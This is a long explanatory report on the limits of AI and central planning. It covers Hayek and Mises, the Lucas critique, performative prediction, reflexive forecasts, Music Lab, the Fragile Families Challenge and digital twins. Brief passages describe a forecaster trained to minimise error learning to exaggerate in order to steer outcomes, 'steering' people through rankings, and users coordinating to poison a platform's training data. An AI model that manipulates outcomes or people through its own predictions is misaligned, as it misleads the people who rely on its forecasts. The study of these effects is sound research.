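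An AI planner might also put a copy of itself in every factory. Each copy could see the local circumstances and act at once, as Hayek said somebody must, and unlike a Soviet manager, it would have no career to protect by hiding spare capacity. If the copies reliably shared one goal, this would remove much of the problem of false reports from managers. It would be a decentralised system with a single owner, which neither side in the original debate had in mind. Human workers could still hide what they know, and the copies would have to keep the same goal while each learned from different experience.

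More computing can also make an economy harder to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that machines may multiply the situations a plan has to cover. If every firm uses AI to invent products and outwit competitors, a central computer has to model an economy full of other computers. Its advantage then depends on how much more capable it is than all the others combined. A planner with today's best computer would therefore find the Soviet economy of 1983 much easier to plan than the economy of 2026.

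### Planning inside large firms

Large companies already plan on an enormous scale. Walmart employs about two million people and distributes goods among its stores by planning rather than through an internal market. Some writers on the left take this as evidence that central planning works, including Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Shalizi quotes a related image from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

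The example shows that planning can work beyond a small workshop. But Mises anticipated it in 1920, when he argued that the branches of a large company can keep meaningful accounts only because markets outside the company set prices for labour, materials and machines. Walmart knows what a lorry costs because other firms make and buy lorries. Shalizi adds that profit gives a firm a clear, narrow objective. A firm can ignore people who don't buy its products, while a national planner is supposed to provide for them.

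Competition also corrects firms' planning mistakes, a check that Gosplan largely escaped. A retailer that keeps stocking the wrong shoes loses customers to other shops and eventually goes bankrupt, so the large firms we see are the ones whose plans worked well enough. A Soviet shoe factory, by contrast, could meet its target with shoes that nobody wanted.

A company that bought up its suppliers and competitors one after another would gradually lose these aids. Once it owned every lorry maker, it would have no outside price for lorries and would have to calculate a price itself. It could use Kantorovich's shadow prices, provided its managers reported honestly what their factories could do.

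## Inflation policy and election polls: forecasts that change what people do

People often change what they do when they hear a forecast about themselves, whereas a storm is unaffected by its forecast. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and fill it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Because of this reflexivity, a planner inside a society has to predict the effects of its own predictions. Greater accuracy may make this harder, since people pay more attention to a forecaster with a good record.

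### The trade-off that disappeared

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that over almost a century British wages had risen faster in years when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar relationship between unemployment and price inflation, and American data from the 1960s fit it closely. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation, but in the 1970s unemployment and inflation rose together.

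| Year | US unemployment | US inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the trade-off would not last. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned the warning into a general criticism of how economists advised governments. In one of his models, sellers see the price of their own product but learn only later what has happened to prices elsewhere. If only their own price has risen, it pays to produce more. If all prices have risen, it doesn't, because everything they buy costs more too. They can't tell which has happened, so they assume some of each and produce a little more. In symbols,

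output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a rise in their own relative price, and θ is the fraction of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and people have long expected inflation of 2 percent. An economist comparing past years finds that output was half a point higher for each extra point of inflation. The government therefore aims for 6 percent inflation every year, hoping to keep output 2 percent above trend. This works at first, but once people expect 6 percent, output returns to trend while inflation stays at 6 percent. To push output 2 percent above trend again, the government would have to raise inflation to 10 percent.

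Erratic policy also makes each surprise less effective at raising output. Lucas derived θ as τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to one quarter, and the same surprise raises output by half as much.

The general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that economic models describe decisions people made under one policy, and people decide differently when they expect another. A model can therefore forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies. Lucas accepted that forecasters at the time were good and would improve. The same criticism would apply to a neural network trained on any amount of past data, unless the data included enough policy changes to show how people respond to them.

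These errors can be large. Earlier economists had estimated the effect of an American tax credit for investment by assuming that firms expected it to be permanent. Lucas calculated that if firms expected such a credit to last about a year and then disappear for about five years, its effect could be around 4.5 times as large, because firms would hurry to buy equipment while it lasted.

The 1970s are weaker evidence for Lucas's critique than textbooks sometimes suggest. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment even if nobody's expectations had changed, and many Keynesian economists thought such causes explained most of what happened. But the logic of the critique doesn't depend on how much of that decade it explains.

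### Rules and announced targets

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, made a related observation in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities start using it to control something. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, as when Soviet managers met their quotas with defective goods. Lucas gives a reason why patterns in economic data break down and suggests a remedy.

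The remedy is for governments to follow announced rules that people understand. If officials improvise, people learn the new policy slowly and in ways that no economist can estimate beforehand. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He claimed that nobody can measure in advance what an official's unannounced decisions will do, not that rules always produce better results than a wise official would.

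Central banks have largely adopted this approach. New Zealand introduced an inflation target in 1990, many other countries followed, and the US Federal Reserve announced a target of 2 percent in 2012. If firms and workers expect the bank to meet its target, they raise prices and wages by about that much, which helps keep inflation near the target. The bank also uses feedback, as a thermostat does, raising interest rates when inflation is too high and lowering them when it is too low.

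A central bank has to earn this belief, and doing so can be painful. The Federal Reserve brought inflation down from 13.5 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983, but unemployment reached 10.8 percent in the process. After inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, it fell to 3 percent within a year while unemployment stayed below 4 percent. People's confidence that inflation would return to 2 percent probably helped, although supply chains were also recovering from the pandemic.

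In return, the bank gives up surprise. It could still raise output by breaking its promise, but people would then expect higher inflation. A planner that needs only one surprise has less reason to keep its promises than one that must govern for decades.

### Can a published forecast come true?

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued in his 1928 thesis that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself. He believed that this problem affected predictions about society in general.

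In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose a poll has a bandwagon effect, meaning that some voters join whichever side is ahead, and a candidate's share of the vote is

result = 0.4 + 0.3 × forecast

Suppose that when a pollster publishes a forecast f, the candidate's vote share becomes 0.4 + 0.3f. A forecast of 0.5 then leads to a share of 0.55, and a forecast of 0.55 leads to 0.565. The pollster can still publish a correct forecast even though the poll changes the vote. That forecast satisfies f = 0.4 + 0.3f, which gives f = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571.

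Simon's argument covers many other reactions too. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, a forecast comes true where the result lies on the diagonal. The line showing the result for each forecast starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal, so at least one forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees the same for forecasts of several quantities at once.

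The guarantee fails if the line has a break. Suppose a forecast of victory makes supporters stay at home, so that the candidate gets 0.55 of the vote when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.45 otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. No public forecast can be right, however intelligent the forecaster, although a secret one could be.

Real electorates probably don't react this abruptly, because supporters differ in how safe a lead must look before they stay home. If the result falls steadily from 0.55 to 0.45 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a forecast of 0.5 comes true. Sharp breaks are more likely where an institution acts on a cutoff, such as a school that gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some number.

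Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even where a correct forecast exists, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster can find it only by knowing exactly how people react, including how far they believe the forecast. If half as many voters followed the polls in the bandwagon example, the result would be 0.4 + 0.15 × forecast. The correct forecast would then be about 0.471, and the candidate would lose instead of winning. Researchers don't know well how strongly voters react to polls. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published work disagrees about how strongly polls draw voters to the leading party or to the one behind.

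Less obvious problems than a sudden jump may also rule out a correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 results refute the claim that public forecasts must fail, but they don't show that forecasters can usually succeed.

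### When retraining settles down

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem since *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a general form. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, which the old model helped to produce. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

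Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three quantities are:

- ε, how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit.
- β, how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the model's error, which tells the training procedure where to move.
- γ, how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model.

In words, people must react weakly enough relative to how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by εβ/γ or less. For a poll scored by its squared error, β equals γ, so the result must move by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. In the bandwagon example, the result moves by 0.3 points, and a pollster who keeps republishing the last result soon gets close to 0.571. In the example where supporters gradually stay at home,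 the result moves by 5 points. A pollster who starts at 0.49 would then publish 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 and so on forever, although 0.5 would have been correct.

A forecast can be stable without having the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which, with suitable numbers, the chance of an event is 0.65 + 0.1 × forecast. A forecast of 0.722 is stable because it matches the chance it produces. But a forecast of 0.75 has a slightly smaller average squared error, because it raises the true chance to 0.725 and makes the event a little less uncertain. A system trained to minimise its error could therefore learn to exaggerate, even if nobody intended it to influence the outcome.

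Later work examined what happens when people react more strongly. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists know no efficient method for finding one. In the worst case, any method based on retraining needs exponentially many rounds, so more computing power would help only a little.

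Forecasters can avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a suitable random mixture is stable however people respond, even if their response has sudden jumps. Common training methods produce such mixtures efficiently. For the poll that no single forecast could get right, a pollster could toss a coin to choose between publishing 0.499 and 0.5. Over many elections, the average forecast would match the average result, although each forecast would be wrong by about five points.

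Forecasts that are right on average can still be worthless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event that is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely otherwise. If a forecaster switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more, the event happens half the time, as predicted, but the forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss. A forecast of 100 percent would make the event happen 99 percent of the time, so the forecaster can predict far more accurately by choosing the outcome than by trying not to influence it.

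### What predictors cannot know about themselves

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. He was attacking "historicism", his term for the view that historical prediction is the main aim of the social sciences. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) attributes that view to the Polish Marxist Adam Schaff, who held that the laws of social development are knowable and that successful predictions had confirmed them.

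Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we can't predict future discoveries, because predicting a discovery would mean already having made it. We therefore can't predict the parts of history that depend on those discoveries. Popper applied this argument to calculating machines as well as people, since no predictor can work out its own future results before it produces them.

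The argument is sound for the content of discoveries, but it leaves many other predictions possible. Someone can predict that engineers will make batteries cheaper without knowing how, and Popper himself accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions. A superintelligence might also predict what people would discover, if it had already discovered the same things. It couldn't predict its own later ideas this way, so the more its inventions changed a society, the less of that society's future it could foresee.

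The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that applies even if nobody discovers anything new. His paper *Physical limits of inference* (2007) studies any device that observes, predicts or remembers facts about the universe containing it. Suppose someone asks such a machine, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Answering "yes" would be wrong because the machine did not answer "no", and answering "no" would be wrong because it did. His later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) traces these proofs to the ancient paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

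Wolpert's theorems show that no device inside a universe can correctly answer every question about it. They hold whatever the laws of physics are, so in a limited sense Laplace was wrong even about a universe without chaos or quantum effects. An earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, extends the result to control by showing that no device can infallibly bring about whatever outcome is specified for the world outside it. Wolpert also proved that a universe can contain at most one "strong" inference device, roughly one that can work out the conclusions of any other.

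These results rule out a perfect and universal predictor, which matters for the claim of total control. They matter much less for the claim of a decisive advantage, because a machine could fail on questions about its own answers and still be right about every army, market and election that those answers don't affect. The theorems also don't limit how often a fallible machine can be right.

### Rivals who make themselves unpredictable

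Voters rarely set out to make a pollster's forecast wrong, but a rival planner might. Suppose a goalkeeper saves half of all penalties after guessing the right direction and none after guessing wrong. If a striker always shoots left, the keeper will soon learn to guess left and save half the shots. If the striker tosses a coin before each shot to choose a side, the keeper will save only a quarter on average, however well the keeper understands the striker's mind. A much weaker forecaster can therefore protect itself from a stronger one by choosing at random.

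When two planners of equal ability both face this problem, each gains by predicting the other and by being hard to predict, so neither can settle on a fixed plan that the other could exploit. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies AI agents that learn by predicting one another's behaviour. It shows theoretically that a global equilibrium in fixed strategies may not exist, but that one in randomised strategies does under standard assumptions.

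Several forecasters can also destabilise a system unintentionally. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, studied groups of AI systems that each retrain on data the others have influenced. They used a table of the strength of each influence to calculate the spectral radius, a number that measures how much a disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes repeatedly around the group. Suppose one trading firm shifts its strategy by 0.5 units for every unit that a second firm shifts, and the second shifts by 1.5 for every unit of the first. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.87, which is below 1, so the two firms are guaranteed to settle down. If the second firm shifts by 3 units instead, the spectral radius rises to 1.22 and they are no longer guaranteed to do so.

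For values above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems in which any learner that sees only local information keeps suffering losses for a long time, whatever method it uses. This result doesn't apply to a planner who can see and coordinate the whole system. A superintelligence that replaced its rivals would therefore avoid this problem, but several competing superintelligences might not.

Randomness protects a weaker player only when the outcome depends on a guess. A goalkeeper with a longer reach, who saves every shot after guessing correctly, would stop half of the random penalties without predicting any better. A goalkeeper fast enough to wait until the ball is kicked could stop all of them, much as the robot hand wins at rock-paper-scissors. A country that chooses its defensive plan at random may still lose to an army strong enough to defeat every possible plan.

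### Reflexivity as a lever

If forecasts change behaviour, a planner can publish them for that purpose. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it is, from steering, which means moving the world towards a state that suits the forecaster. They call the ability to steer "performative power". For a shopping site that gets 80 percent of its search traffic from Google, they estimate that Google could influence about 30 percent of the site's incoming traffic by ranking it lower. Ranking influences people less directly than the arguments tested in persuasion experiments, but it can still steer them.

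Some models have changed markets in a similar way. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Traders used the formula to decide what to pay, so prices moved closer to it and the model "made itself true". After the stock market crash of October 1987, the formula fit prices less well again because traders paid more for protection against another crash.

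Forecasts influence people most where people want to do what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and gives bank runs as an example. Savers who expect a run withdraw their money and cause one. A forecast of either a run or calm comes true if everyone believes it, so a trusted forecaster can choose which one happens. In July 2012, when investors feared that the euro might break up, Mario Draghi promised that the European Central Bank would do whatever it took to preserve it. Spain's ten-year borrowing costs fell from more than 7 percent to less than 6 within two months, and the central bank never had to use the bond-buying programme it announced to back up the promise.

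Competition weakens this power. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, even with only two platforms offering identical services, each has zero performative power, because users can leave whichever one tries to steer them. Users can also resist by coordinating. Suppose 1 percent of users add the same rare mark to their data, always paired with the label they want. If the mark otherwise appears in only one record in 10,000, an ideal learning system will give them that label at least 99 percent of the time. This assumes that the platform keeps learning from their data and doesn't detect the plan.

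Steering people also makes it harder for a planner to learn about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A planner who intervenes everywhere gets little evidence about what people would have done otherwise.

People can also stop following a forecaster whose predictions miss. In the bandwagon example, a pollster who wants the candidate to win only needs to publish a forecast above 0.333, which lifts the result above 0.5. A pollster who publishes 0.9 instead gets a result of 0.67, a visible miss of 23 points. If half of the voters who followed the polls then stop, the pollster will have to publish more than 0.667 next time for the same candidate to win.

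## Hit songs, family outcomes and simulated populations: how predictable people are

A forecast can be wrong even when it is kept secret and so can't change anyone's behaviour. Record companies don't publish their sales forecasts, yet their experts routinely fail to pick hits. To find out whether better data would help, social scientists have measured how well anyone can predict the success of songs and online posts, and the lives of individual families. Forecasts for individuals are poor even with very rich data, while forecasts for large groups are often good.

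### Eight histories of one music chart

History happens only once, so we can't tell whether a hit song would become a hit again under the same conditions. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same music market eight times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, who could listen to, rate and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned each of the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", which all started with no downloads, and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

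The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In an example Watts later gave, "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. The worlds then differed even more, and the gap between hits and flops widened.

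A forecast based only on the songs would have to be the same for all eight worlds. If a song got 2 percent of downloads in one world and 8 percent in another, the best single forecast would be 5 percent, which is off by three points in both. More data about the melody or teenagers' tastes would not reduce this error, because the songs were identical and random assignment made the audiences alike.

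The Pólya's urn model shows how such differences arise. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either song, and the second has a two-thirds chance of choosing the same one. In the long run every final split is equally likely, so a song is as likely to end up near 90 percent as near 50. But the split settles early. If a song has 50 of the first 100 downloads, its final share will be between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100. An observer can therefore forecast the result fairly well after the first hundred downloads, but can't forecast the winner before the launch.

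A planner doesn't need a forecast to choose the winner. Salganik and Watts's *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. Social influence made the winners hard to predict, but it also let whoever controlled the displayed ranking promote songs that listeners would otherwise have ignored.

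### Who will share a link?

Social media give researchers millions of small hits and flops to study. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often people would repost a link on Twitter, using only what someone could know before the link went out. They measured success by R², which compares a set of forecasts with the simple strategy of always forecasting the average:

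R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors when always forecasting the average)

Suppose four pupils have grades of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Forecasting the average, 2.75, for all of them gives squared errors totalling 1.25. Forecasts of 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 3 give squared errors totalling 0.5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/1.25, or 0.6. R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that do only as well as the average.

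Martin and colleagues used 852 million posts from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last. The topics of the post and its link predicted little, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how widely people had shared the user's earlier posts raised R² to 0.42, or to 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. Past sharing alone predicted almost as well as all the other features combined.

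To see how much of the remaining variation might be due to chance, the researchers simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. Each person who shared a link had a fixed chance of passing it on to each neighbour in the network. The forecaster knew who posted the link first and, in the most favourable case, exactly how contagious the link was.

| Contagiousness of the links | Highest possible R² |
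|---|---|
| Same for all links, known exactly | 0.93 |
| Varies by 15% between links, known exactly | 0.60 |
| Same for all links, estimated with a typical error of 20% | 0.8 |
| Same for all links, estimated with a typical error of 30% | below 0.6 |

The last two rows assume a somewhat higher average contagiousness than the second. Variation between links probably lowers the limit because the more contagious ones can either die out at once or reach a very large audience. The simulation simplifies how people share links. Its limit applies to a forecaster who knows only who posts first and how contagious the link is. Someone who also knew which followers would be online and in the mood to share at the right moment could do better, but nobody could collect that information before the link went out.

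### The Fragile Families Challenge

Family life might seem easier to predict than hits, since incomes and school records change slowly. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this with data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents, teachers and children repeatedly and had visited their homes. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also released six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The task was to predict the same six outcomes for the other half:

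- the child's average grade
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it suffered, such as hunger or unpaid bills
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the best reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.05 means it is 2.5 percent smaller.

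The organisers also built a simple model from four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams failed on the same few children. This suggests that the methods were not the main problem.

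*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice. Cantrell and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, the chosen model beat a single-variable model by only 0.01. The most predictable outcomes were those that change slowly or follow a regular course, such as whether the child's parents were married (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The paper does not test the newest models, including ones pretrained on many different data tables.

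### A basement, a neighbour and a death

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to learn what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. The children's names are pseudonyms. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4 for Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but that term he worked in the basement and played video games. Bella's father died after the last survey that the model could use, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school.

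Other causes already existed when the interviewers collected the data. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, but no survey question covered the neighbour. Hennessey chose "not very close" to describe her relationship with her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. That answer did not show that they fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out.

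Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error into two parts:

total error = variation among people with identical data + error in estimating the average for such people

They call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. They use "irreducible" more narrowly than this report does, to mean only that the error could not be reduced with the variables the researchers had. A question about neighbours could have reduced the error for Lola, but no survey at age nine could have recorded the later death of Bella's father.

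The working paper *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) explains why more data is not a simple remedy. Adding families reduces the learning error but leaves the variation among people with identical data unchanged. Adding variables reduces that variation but can increase the learning error, because each combination of answers becomes rarer. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2<sup>12,942</sup> combinations, so practically every child would be unique.

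The six-year gap also makes this a hard test. A planner with access to Charles's computer would have noticed the video games within days and could have told his parents, without forecasting anything when he was nine. Constant surveillance would help a planner mostly by shortening the forecast it needs, which makes feedback possible. Even so, the planner could not have prevented the death of Bella's father unless it could detect and treat the cause.

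### Would records on millions of people help?

Several countries keep linked records on their whole population, which provide far more cases than any survey. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) used Danish records of about six million people to train life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. For people aged 30 to 55, it predicted who would die within four years better than actuarial tables and several other kinds of models. Its predictions were more accurate for people with more health events on record.

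*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding comparison, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to 2020. Some used government records on about six million people, and others used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382. One team used software described in *The Book of Life approach* (2025) to turn each person's records into a plain-text biography for a language model.

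The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened (precision) with the share of actual births that the model predicted (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model based on government records identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of the people it predicted would have a child did. This gives an F1 score of 0.59.

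| Method | Government records | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| People's stated plans to have a child | not recorded | 0.64 |
| Language model reading biographies | 0.57 | not tried |
| Best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The survey scores look somewhat better than they should because births were more common in that sample. But when the organisers tested both winning models on the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors. With the government records, adding more than about 100,000 people hardly improved accuracy. Asking people whether they planned to have a child was more useful than 25 years of records on their jobs, homes and relatives. A planner can therefore learn a lot with little effort by asking people, unless they have a reason to lie, as Soviet factory managers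 did.

Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling on how well births can be predicted by simulating a population in which only age, partnership and plans affect births, and everyone sticks to their plans. Chance affects only the month of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. The ceiling is lower if failed contraception causes 17 percent of births than if it causes 1 percent. The best entries fell well short of the ceiling, so some of their error may be reducible. However, the simulation leaves out other accidents, such as breakups, and Sivak and colleagues think the real ceiling is probably lower.

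### Chance or missing data?

In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) concludes from results like these that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, or in 2014 that Donald Trump would win the presidency twice. He blames a lack of adequate data, not randomness, and argues that AI would fail at central planning for the same reason that human planners did. His later book, *Imperfect Oracle*, extends the argument to revolutions and romance, according to Harvard Law School. Whether two people fall in love, for example, may depend on childhood experiences and on that morning's weather. Sunstein accepts that AI could give accurate probabilities even in such cases, and that better data would narrow some of its ranges.

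In the Fragile Families Challenge, one of Sunstein's main examples, the models predicted outcomes six years ahead and only slightly outperformed simple four-variable models, which themselves did better than chance. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, The Regulatory Review's summary of Sunstein's argument, wrongly says that the models predicted outcomes for the following year and did only slightly better than chance.

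If missing data caused these failures, better data might remove them. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to calling any outcome unpredictable based on one dataset. A forecast can fail because researchers measured the outcome or its causes badly, left out some causes, or chose the wrong model. Only the error that remains after fixing all of these problems is truly random, and Yan and Rahal argue that we can never know whether we have fixed them all. They write that life trajectories that look unpredictable today "may be trivial to predict in the future".

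This objection is strong against the Fragile Families results. They show how well researchers could predict outcomes from one survey with the methods of the time, and better data or methods might improve the predictions, as they did in weather forecasting. The objection is weaker against the Dutch ceiling, which relies on medical evidence about conception, although future tests might predict some of what now looks like chance.

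The objection mostly doesn't apply to Music Lab. The researchers observed different outcomes from the same songs and equivalent audiences, so they didn't have to infer the role of chance from a model's failure. In principle, someone who knew every participant's mind, and which world the computer would assign them to, might have predicted all eight charts, but nobody could have known all that before the participants arrived. Martin and colleagues' simulation also avoids the objection, but only for its own simplified network.

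Sunstein is therefore right that AI can't predict hits long in advance, but the Challenge is weaker evidence for this than Music Lab. A superintelligence might find ways to measure what the Fragile Families survey missed, but studying the 48 songs more carefully would not have let it predict in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit.

### Simulating a society

A planner could also try to simulate everyone instead of looking for patterns in past data. The physicist Dirk Helbing led the best-known proposal of this kind, FuturICT, which sought about one billion euros from the European Union over ten years. Its "Living Earth Simulator" would have modelled economies, epidemics and conflicts on a global scale, using data from a worldwide network of sensors. In January 2013 the European Commission chose to fund research on graphene and the human brain instead, so the simulator was never tested.

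In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, Helbing (2015) warns against trying to run society from the top like "a perfect clockwork". Patterns in past data are a poor guide at tipping points, when a society changes fundamentally, and Helbing thinks these moments matter most. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, made poor predictions partly because advertisements and changes to the search engine altered what people typed. Helbing also reports, without citing a study, that companies predict individual behaviour correctly more than 90 percent of the time. Anyone can reach that figure by predicting routine behaviour, such as commuters going to work.

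Language models have made it much easier to simulate people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The resulting agents matched the real people's answers to a long-running social survey about 69 percent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81 percent of the time, so the agents were 85 percent as accurate as the people were. On this relative measure, agents that knew only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored 71 percent. The interview agents were less accurate at predicting how people would behave in economic games with real money.

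Results were less encouraging in a harder test in 2025. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared real people with their "digital twins", language models given a person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own was about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins also differed from one another less than real people do, and they were more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. A planner who relied on them would be worst informed about poor people and political radicals, who may be the most likely to disrupt its plans.

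*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole lives using a language model trained on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Continuing a life from a random point, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at that event 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the best competing method. Its predictions of when a particular event would happen were off by 4.2 years on average. Yet the ages at which its simulated people married, had children and died closely followed the real pattern for the population.

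Better models may make simulated individuals much more like real ones, but even a perfect simulation of the song market could not predict which chart would emerge. Music Lab's eight worlds contained real people and still produced eight different charts, and a perfect simulation run eight times would do the same. Like an ensemble of weather forecasts, it would give a planner the range of possible outcomes and the likelihood of each.

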